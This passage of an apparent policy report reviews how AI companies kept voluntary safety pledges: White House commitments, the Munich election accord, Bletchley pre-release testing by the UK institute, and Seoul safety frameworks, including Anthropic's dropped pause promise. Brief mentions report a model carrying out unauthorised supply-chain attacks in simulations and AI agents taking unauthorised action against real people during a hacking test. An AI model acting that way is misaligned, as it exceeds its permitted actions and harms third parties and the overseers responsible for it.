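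The companies' scores differ even more sharply by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, the same month they promised to set up or join such a body. The timing makes the forum one of the more plausible effects of the pledge, but the evidence is circumstantial, because the companies might have wanted an industry association anyway.

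In an earlier review, MIT Technology Review questioned the original seven companies a year after they made the commitments and found more red-teaming and watermarking. But here too, it was unclear whether the companies would have taken these steps anyway, according to the Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024).

### Is it fair to score only what companies disclose?

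Wang and colleagues concede that a company might keep its promises and still score badly. They argue that the public may reasonably ask for evidence because these were prominent public promises by companies that say they favour transparency. They add that relying on companies' own publications treats the companies equally, since each can raise its score by publishing more.

This is a good argument about what companies ought to do, because a company that keeps its conduct secret avoids the reputational pressure that is supposed to make it keep its promise. It is a weaker defence of the scores as a measure of compliance. Wang and colleagues treat the sixth commitment as the only one that requires companies to publish anything, though the first also commits them to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. Together, those two commitments account for ten of the 30 tests. A company that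 did the work covered by the other 20 kept its promises even if it published nothing about it.

Companies have an obvious reason to stay silent about the security of their model weights, since a detailed description of the defences would help a thief, but they can reveal that a defence exists without explaining how it works. Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described controls on who could reach their models. Each of the three tests on weight security had at least one company that passed it, so the eleven companies that scored zero could probably have published something without much risk.

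The scores are best read as a measure of how much of the pledge an outsider could confirm from what the companies had published. By that standard, an average of 53 per cent is poor, given that nearly all the companies had signed more than a year earlier. Reporting this figure as the share of promises that companies kept would be a mistake.

### The Munich accord on elections

The Brennan Center's ratings concern a different pledge, which technology companies made at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) reported that the companies promised to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections. Twenty companies announced the accord, and the number of signatories reached 27. Their eight commitments included developing tools that identify AI-generated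 content, detecting and responding to deceptive election material on their platforms, working with civil society and being open with the public about their efforts.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the signatories reported on three occasions: in reply to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, in an update for the accord's website that September, and in reply to the Brennan Center's own request in December. For each occasion, it rated whether a company had met each commitment, partly met it, or made no progress or failed to report, and then used the best of the three ratings for each commitment.

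About 85 per cent of the companies gave the senator some information. Fewer than half submitted an update for the website, and only 12 of the 27 replied to the Brennan Center. Across the three occasions, companies that reported addressed an average of 66.4 per cent of the eight commitments, leaving out between two and three. Failing to report was also a lapse, because the companies had promised openness.

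Some replies were too vague to assess. The social media platform X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without describing what they did. Google, by contrast, told Warner about specific election information panels and a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund.

According to the Brennan Center's appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the reviewers assumed that everything the companies told them was true, but gave the lowest rating to any company that didn't reply. Missing reports accounted for 65.5 per cent of the lowest ratings. A low rating given for a missing report is not evidence that the company did nothing about elections.

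Wang and colleagues' scores have the same weakness, although the Brennan Center handled one problem better. It could mark a commitment "not applicable", as it did for Arm, which designs computer processors and could not reasonably be expected to moderate political videos. It also allowed partial credit, which revealed a disagreement about methods that a yes-or-no test would have hidden. The Brennan Center (2025) rated Adobe as having partly met the commitment to detect deceptive content. Adobe had told Warner that it considered detection tools too inaccurate and preferred to attach records of origin to files.

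The emails about the White House commitments never led to comparable ratings, and they suggest that such ratings would have been hard to produce. The Brennan Center asked companies to address each numbered commitment. Google, Inflection and Palantir did so, Amazon sent a general statement, and Microsoft answered only about elections. Google's evidence that it had kept the information-sharing commitment included its signing of another pledge, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024.

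The Brennan Center blamed the design of the Munich accord for much of this. The accord had no agreed measures of progress, compulsory reports or outside audits, and it did not include civil society groups that could have checked on the companies. The Center proposed that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, which a board of academics and civil society experts would supervise. That would address the problem both reviews ran into, though companies would have to agree to give the auditors access.

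### After the change of administration

Donald Trump won the presidential election of November 2024 after promising to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. For FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, a reporter asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position hadn't changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce replied with general statements about safety or working with the government, without answering the question.

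Outside experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected less federal pressure on companies and less attention to safety. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in most of the areas the commitments covered. Both could be right if companies continued the work but had less reason to disclose it.

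Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Nobody formally cancelled the commitments, but the new administration had no interest in enforcing them informally. When Biden's White House announced them, it had said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, which was the closest thing the commitments had to a monitoring system.

In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company still followed them and was working on a fix, and that the removal was not a change in substance, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Wang and colleagues later presented the affected page as a model for other companies because it matched each pledge with what Anthropic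 had done about it.

Anthropic updated that page in July 2026. The page still describes the company's red-teaming, bug bounties, protections for its models and reports on each new model family. It also names related pledges, such as the Seoul commitments and an international code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, but not the White House commitments of 2023. Anthropic evidently kept up the practices after it stopped citing the promise, so it is hard to credit the promise with sustaining them. Two months after the update, Anthropic's chief executive signed Trump's accord at the White House, as did Musk, whose company had stayed out of Biden's.

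## The Bletchley Park summit of 2023

Under the White House commitments, companies tested their own models and chose how much to publish about the results. At Bletchley Park, just over three months after the first companies signed, many of the same companies agreed that governments should test new models too, before and after release. Britain launched an institute to do the testing. Of all the promises companies have made at AI summits, this one is the most likely to have changed how they work, but the institute still has no legal power to make a company give it access to a model.

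### The guest list

Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who helped organise the summit, expected about 100 guests, split roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The official guest list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), gives the names of organisations instead of people. Without the host, there were 120:

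| Type of participant | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Academic and civil society bodies | 46 |
| Companies and related organisations | 40 |
| Governments | 27 |
| Multilateral organisations, such as the UN and the OECD | 7 |

The government counted civil society together with academia, which is the only reason civil society looks well represented here. About half of the 46 organisations in this combined group were universities, national academies and university research centres. Several others, such as the Centre for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center, specialised in the dangers of advanced AI. A handful, including the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy and Technology, worked on rights and discrimination. There was no trade union. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) noted that 20 of the 40 industry guests had their headquarters in the United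 States.

### The letter from the groups left out

Shortly before the summit, more than 100 civil society organisations wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the event "a missed opportunity". Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reported that three British organisations had coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, union federations from Europe and America, and the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers. Mozilla also signed, although the Mozilla Foundation was on the summit's guest list.

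The signatories objected that nobody at the summit would represent the workers and communities most affected by AI, while the companies building frontier systems would help shape the rules for them. They also argued that the agenda concentrated on remote, catastrophic risks when algorithms were already getting people fired and lenders were already profiling applicants by postcode.

The organisers had arranged four preparatory events, with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK. Stephanie Hare, writing in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, thought these could not replace the expertise of unions, civil liberties groups and children's rights organisations.

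Clifford argued that the meeting had to be small because Bletchley Park is a small venue and the summit needed a tight focus. DIGIT quoted him as saying this meant "very tough choices about invitations". A witness before a House of Commons committee defended the summit's choice of subject. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and the witness expected companies to release models in 2024 that had taken 10 to 100 times as much investment. Sunak said that people needn't lose sleep over the existential risks, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they materialised.

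The size of the venue explains why there were few guests, but not why 40 of the organisations came from industry and none was a union. The summit's focus is a better justification, since a union can contribute less than a testing laboratory on whether the next model could help someone make a weapon. But the signatories disputed that focus, and they would probably have objected to it even at a larger venue.

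### What governments and companies agreed

On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, issued a joint declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to study the risks together and develop their own policies. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities, but imposed no duties on them. The countries also backed a scientific report on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and an interim version came out in May 2024.

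A smaller group made the testing pledge on the second day. Ten countries and the EU took part, but China did not. The participating companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

Sunak called the result "a historic agreement" in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. The text is much weaker. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, but no company promised to hand over a particular model, give testers a minimum amount of time, or delay a release if the tests went badly. On the day, UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) found it unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

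Governments also accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". Most of the leading developers are American, so this wording gave the US government a better claim to test their models than the British government had. The participants added that governments remain responsible for protecting citizens wherever companies deploy the models, but this gave British testers no right of access.

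Australia took part in the summit, and its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, welcomed it but said voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

### How six companies' policies compared with 42 recommended practices

On 27 October, the week before the summit, six companies published their safety policies at the request of Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary. The government released its own list of 42 recommended practices the same day. One group of practices, "responsible capability scaling", included a safety framework that sets out when the developer would slow down or pause. The list was a point of reference that no company had to follow, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

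A group of 15 researchers, some of them at Cambridge, quickly compared the policies with the list. As Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues explain in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best*, a company got two points for each practice its policy met, one for each it might meet and zero for each it failed to meet, up to a maximum of 84.

| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
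|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Controls and audits of training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Had not yet published a capability scaling policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Had not yet published its scaling policy |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting on models and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | Security of model weights; preventing misuse |

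Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues write that no company met more than 82 per cent of the practices, but their scoring also gives points for practices that a company only possibly met. Anthropic's 82 per cent is about 69 points. A company with that total could have clearly met as few as 27 practices, if it possibly met the other 15, and no more than 34. Anthropic therefore clearly met between 64 and 81 per cent of the practices.

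No company had invited outsiders to examine its training data or shown that it was ready to withdraw a model quickly in response to serious misuse. Every company followed the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers took as a sign that the practice was worded too vaguely.

The companies had never agreed to follow the list and published their policies on the day it appeared, so a low score did not mean that a company had broken a promise. The review is more useful as a rough baseline, which the later scoring of the White House commitments lacked. In October 2023, only Anthropic had published a capability scaling policy. In Seoul, six months after the Bletchley summit, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks.

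Ó hÉigeartaigh drew a stronger conclusion in the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*, arguing that "we cannot rely on voluntary self-regulation" and that regulators need power to intervene at every stage of development, as they do with new medicines. The scores show that policies were incomplete when governments first asked for them, but not whether companies would have completed them without a law.

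### What the civil society participants asked for

On the first day of the summit, seven organisations and five individual researchers who attended issued a joint statement, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They wanted governments to enforce existing laws against the harm AI was already causing, and to add new ones. They also wanted companies to be required to disclose information about their systems and let independent testers examine them at every stage of development and use. They said research that informs policy should be free of industry influence, with regulators and researchers setting the terms of access. The signatories admitted that they were "a limited few" who could not speak for everyone affected.

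Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, a group that studies the power of the technology industry, spoke to government leaders and company executives on the second day (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). She mainly argued that a few companies controlled the chips, cloud computing and data that large models need, and that the race to build ever larger models would entrench those companies. She also responded to the testing pledge, which Sunak had just announced. She welcomed independent testing, but called the companies' voluntary consensus "fragile" until lawmakers wrote it into national rules. She asked whether testers would have enough access, money and legal protection, and wanted companies to address the risks testers found before releasing a system to the wider market.

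The summit's texts reflected few of these demands. The declaration came out on the same day as the communiqué, so the communiqué can't have shaped it. Countries did mention employment, housing and justice among the areas where AI already poses risks, and said that bias and privacy needed attention. These points resemble those in the open letter, but governments may well have settled the wording before the letter appeared.

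The testing statement came closer to what the communiqué's signatories wanted, since it gave governments a role in external tests. Sunak said that companies should not "mark their own homework", a metaphor the signatories had used the day before. But on 26 October he had already complained that only developers tested their models, and had announced the institute. The statement also lacked the compulsion the signatories considered essential.

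The European Union and California later required some transparency by law. But the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, so it is hard to show that the Bletchley summit influenced that law.

Britain has passed no law that makes testing compulsory. When a House of Commons committee asked Donelan soon after the summit whether to expect an AI bill in that parliamentary session, she said no and pointed to "that landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing". One would expect this if pledges weaken the demand for rules, as they did in the experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz. It isn't proof, because Sunak had said before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate, asking how the government could write sensible laws for something it didn't yet fully understand.

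In July 2025, a minister in the next government, asked about compulsory testing, replied instead that the government would bring forward AI legislation, according to the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that in November 2026 the institute still had no power to compel companies to share their models.

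### Which models the institute has tested

Within about three months of the summit, the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, began testing models before their release. It first named models it had tested before release in late 2024, when it and its American counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, a minister told the UK Parliament.

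The AI Security Institute has continued to publish results. In November 2025 it reported on a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had supplied before release. In 2026 it published tests of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

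A published test does not prove that the company kept the pledge, because the institute also tests models that are already public. For example, it evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose developer took no part in the Bletchley statement. The evidence is firmer for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had tested both before Anthropic launched them, according to the official record of the debate, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

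Google's record on pre-release access is mixed. TIME reported that Google DeepMind did not give the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it in March 2025. A spokesperson replied that the institute had tested the model but did not say when. The company provided early access to Gemini 3 later that year, according to a question in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same for their latest models. The minister declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities, and gave much the same reply to a question about xAI's model in the UK Parliament's *Grok* (2026).

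In May 2026 a minister said that the institute had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, according to Hansard, but engagement doesn't necessarily include testing. Nine companies joined the testing statement, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one. The public record shows pre-release tests of models from three of them, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Microsoft agreed to work with the institute on testing in May 2026, two and a half years after the summit. In its announcements, the institute has not identified any model from Amazon, Inflection, Meta, Mistral or xAI as one it tested before release. Some of these companies may have given access privately, and others may have released nothing that the institute considered worth testing, but outsiders can't tell which.

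The terms of access vary by company. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have made agreements with the government that include working with the AI Security Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the institute non-public tools and technical details for testing their safeguards.

### What happens when a test finds a problem

Companies often fix the problems the institute finds. Its tests before release have revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that ministers say the findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before deployment. This is the best evidence that the pledge has had practical effects, though it comes mainly from the government that runs the institute.

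A company can also release the model anyway. In the Lords debate of June 2026, one peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models regardless. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister did not dispute the account or offer the power, but replied that the government had advised companies on how to protect themselves.

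American officials had just used legal powers against the same models. Another peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off access for everyone who was not a US citizen. By the time of the debate, the models were unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. The order may have been unwise, but it shows how much more a government can do with a binding rule than with an invitation to test.

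### How much credit the pledge deserves

One government now routinely tests frontier models before release, which none did before 2023. Developers also give something up when they grant access, since they expose a valuable secret and risk an embarrassing result. The testing can go wrong. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests.

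It is less clear whether companies gave access because of what they agreed at the summit. Sunak said at the summit that companies would deepen the access they already gave to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the institute's forerunner, so some cooperation predated the agreement. Taking part in the statement also does not predict which companies cooperated. Cohere was not in the testing session but later agreed to work with the institute. Meta and xAI were in the session, but neither has any publicly confirmed pre-release tests.

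The institute's usefulness to developers probably explains the change better than the companies' promise does. The institute hired skilled researchers, and Sunak had put £100 million into its forerunner. A company that lets these researchers attack its safeguards learns about weaknesses before criminals find them. The summit still deserves some credit, because Britain launched the institute as its contribution to the testing plan.

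The hardest test of the promise came in September 2026. On the 22nd, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. An American official justified the request by saying "they're American companies". The aim was to make sure US systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

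Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access resumed after 17 days. The Trump administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain had no legal means of getting the models sooner, and the companies had not promised in 2023 to put British testers ahead of their own government.

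## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to stop work on a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they had set in advance. Most signatories published their frameworks as promised, but four of the leading ones have since weakened their commitment to stop work.

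### What the companies signed

The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. The UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Unlike the White House commitments, the list included developers from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

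AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, has eight numbered paragraphs. Under the central ones, a company assesses a model's risks before deploying it. Next, it sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explains how it chose them and gives examples. It then describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard is sufficient, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

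Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys the model. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development.

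The signatories also affirmed a list of existing good practices, such as red-teaming, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images, which closely matches the White House commitments of 2023. The Seoul commitments added the framework with its thresholds, a deadline for publishing it and the promise to stop.

### Where the company judges itself

Under the commitments, companies continue with a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Each company chooses its own thresholds, tests its own model, decides whether the safeguards are good enough and acts on that decision. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* quotes Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, describing the thresholds as levels of risk "beyond which they won't release their model", which makes them sound more fixed than they are.

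Outsiders have a role, but the company controls most of it. Companies should define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody has to approve the thresholds. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the text and also qualifies the use of outside test results and the sharing of confidential information with governments. Companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. They may keep information secret if they judge that publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society.

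The definition of frontier AI creates another loophole because it covers only models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A company slightly behind its rivals could argue that the duties to test and to stop don't yet apply to it. It would still have to publish a framework, because all the signatories promised to do so.

Two provisions limit this discretion. Under the first, it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, which rules out thresholds too vague for any evidence to show a breach. Under the second, companies may change their approach as the science develops, but they must announce the changes and give reasons. Neither provision carries a penalty, but both give critics a definite standard for judging a company's conduct.

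### Who published a framework

METR, a research organisation that proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023, keeps a list of them. A copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from March 2025, a month after the deadline, and another from December 2025 give the following picture:

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
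| Draft in March 2025, full version by December 2025 | xAI |
| Related document only | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Nothing published by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Twelve of the 20 signatories had a framework on both dates, if the March figure includes xAI's draft. The companies that missed the deadline apparently felt little pressure to catch up. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight signatories without a framework, including all three Chinese ones.

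More recent evidence covers fewer companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven had signed in Seoul. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework more than a year after the deadline.

The Seoul commitments probably caused some companies to publish safety policies. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and seven months later there were 12. Microsoft, which had referred the British government to OpenAI's unfinished policy in 2023, published its own. Some companies published their first policy in the week of the deadline, and their promise to do so by then is the most natural explanation.

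Comparing signatories with other companies gives weaker evidence that the commitments led developers to adopt safety frameworks. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign, and neither had a framework in June 2026. But the Chinese companies that did sign hadn't published one by the end of 2025 either, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese developers. The leading American developers had adopted their policies before they signed in Seoul. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months.

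### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a weak document. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks as of December 2025. Nine have thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. The Seoul text covers all three, but only six of the 20 signatories have frameworks that do: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

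The missing elements aren't always a breach, because companies may define thresholds by measures other than capabilities, such as estimates of risk. Cohere's framework, for instance, mostly covers harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. These are serious, but the companies had promised a framework focused on severe risks from frontier models. METR notes that Cohere and Nvidia do not focus solely on catastrophic risk.

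The Midas Project, a watchdog group, issued the first grades for quality. Nine days after the deadline, its tracker listed a B- for Anthropic, the best grade, and an F for six companies, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Meta was among them despite having published a framework, because the group compared each document with the Seoul text instead of just checking that it existed.

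Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the 12 frameworks in far more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scoring them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. In its ratings, SaferAI gives a company 0 per cent on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention and 100 per cent for exemplary treatment (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025).

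Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries that have managed deadly risks for decades, and Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in a young field. A comparison within the AI industry is fairer. They calculated that a company matching the best existing practice in the industry on every criterion would score 51 per cent, almost three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting what their rivals already do.

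The gap was largest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the best practices together scored 75 per cent and the median score was 20. Only Anthropic described anything like an executive in charge of risk, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Other industries have long had such posts, so the novelty of AI does not justify leaving them out. In risk measurement, even the best practices together scored only 28 per cent, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

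Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development. They concluded that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for outsiders trying to hold it to account. They assessed only written commitments, so a low score doesn't prove that a company acted carelessly.

The latest ratings come from the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, in which seven outside experts graded companies in six areas, including their safety frameworks. For that area, they considered how a company identifies risks, whether it turns them into measurable thresholds, what safeguards follow and who oversees the process.

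| Company | Signed in Seoul? | Framework by June 2026? | Grade for framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- |
| Alibaba | No | No | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

Alibaba received a better grade than Mistral, even though Mistral had signed the commitments and Alibaba had neither signed them nor published a safety framework. Reviewers gave Alibaba and Z.ai some credit for having dedicated safety teams, so the grades do not purely reflect published documents. Reviewers also weighted the evidence as they saw fit.

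Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers add the safety controls they need. This is a reasonable objection to some of the index's criteria, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised, where it could have made this argument.

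The three assessments used different methods, but all ranked Anthropic first and found its framework well short of good. Because their evaluators have similar views about AI risk, this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if a sceptic had reached the same result.

None of these ratings can show whether a company follows its framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that this is often unclear, and names Anthropic and G42 as the most notable examples of companies that had promised outside checks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic has "substantially implemented" its framework, but it bases this on the company's own answer to a survey.

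### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, six weeks after the Paris summit, without a report on its safety tests. A short report followed on 16 April, and a more detailed one on 28 April. That August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter.

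Google said that the March version was "experimental", and that it had tested the model and would publish the results when it made the model generally available. But it had already opened the experimental version to free users of its Gemini app. A spokesperson told TIME that Google was honouring its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

Whether Google broke its promise depends on how one reads the commitments. The signatories affirmed that they would "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses, but they set no deadline for doing so. Read literally, the text does not rule out Google's five-week delay in reporting. The signatories also had to assess a model's risks before deploying it, which Google says it did.

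The parliamentarians made the stronger argument about the purpose of reporting. If a company publishes a safety report with a model, outsiders can object before millions of people depend on it, but a report published weeks later can only describe what has already happened. If a company can postpone its report by calling a release experimental, it decides when its duty to report begins. In their letter, the parliamentarians asked Google to set a timetable for future reports, which would have supplied the detail missing from the Seoul text.

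### xAI's missing final version

xAI met the February 2025 deadline only with a draft. In it the company promised a revised version within three months, but May passed without one. In July it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, although it still had no final framework. It published one on 20 August, more than six months after the Seoul deadline. No government penalised the delay, and the text gave none of them the power to.

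xAI's final version was an improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited it with quantitative thresholds, which most companies avoid. Numbers are easier to check than words such as "severe", so xAI did better on this point than rivals with higher grades.

But the index also found that xAI had not specified what it would do when a model crossed a threshold. xAI says it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures. In 2026 the reviewers found no procedure that linked a breach to a decision about release, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". In the Seoul text, companies promised "explicit processes" for a model that reaches a threshold. xAI's failure to provide them matters more than the missed date, although the date was much easier for journalists and watchdogs to notice.

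### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the model for many of the other frameworks. The original September 2023 version "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0 removed that promise on 24 February 2026.

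Anthropic's old promise was never absolute. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces an escape clause in the footnotes. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, published in October 2024, five months after Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, also let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would also press the US government to act. This change attracted far less attention than the 2026 revision.

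Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the new version. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For biological risks, models passed most of the quick tests, so the company couldn't argue that the danger was low, but those tests weren't enough to prove that it was high. Governments had also moved more slowly than the company had hoped, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

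Anthropic withdrew the promise mainly because of competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if the company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so keeping the promise had never required a pause when the company withdrew it.

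The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It has moved stronger security, of the kind needed against state-backed thieves, to the recommendations.

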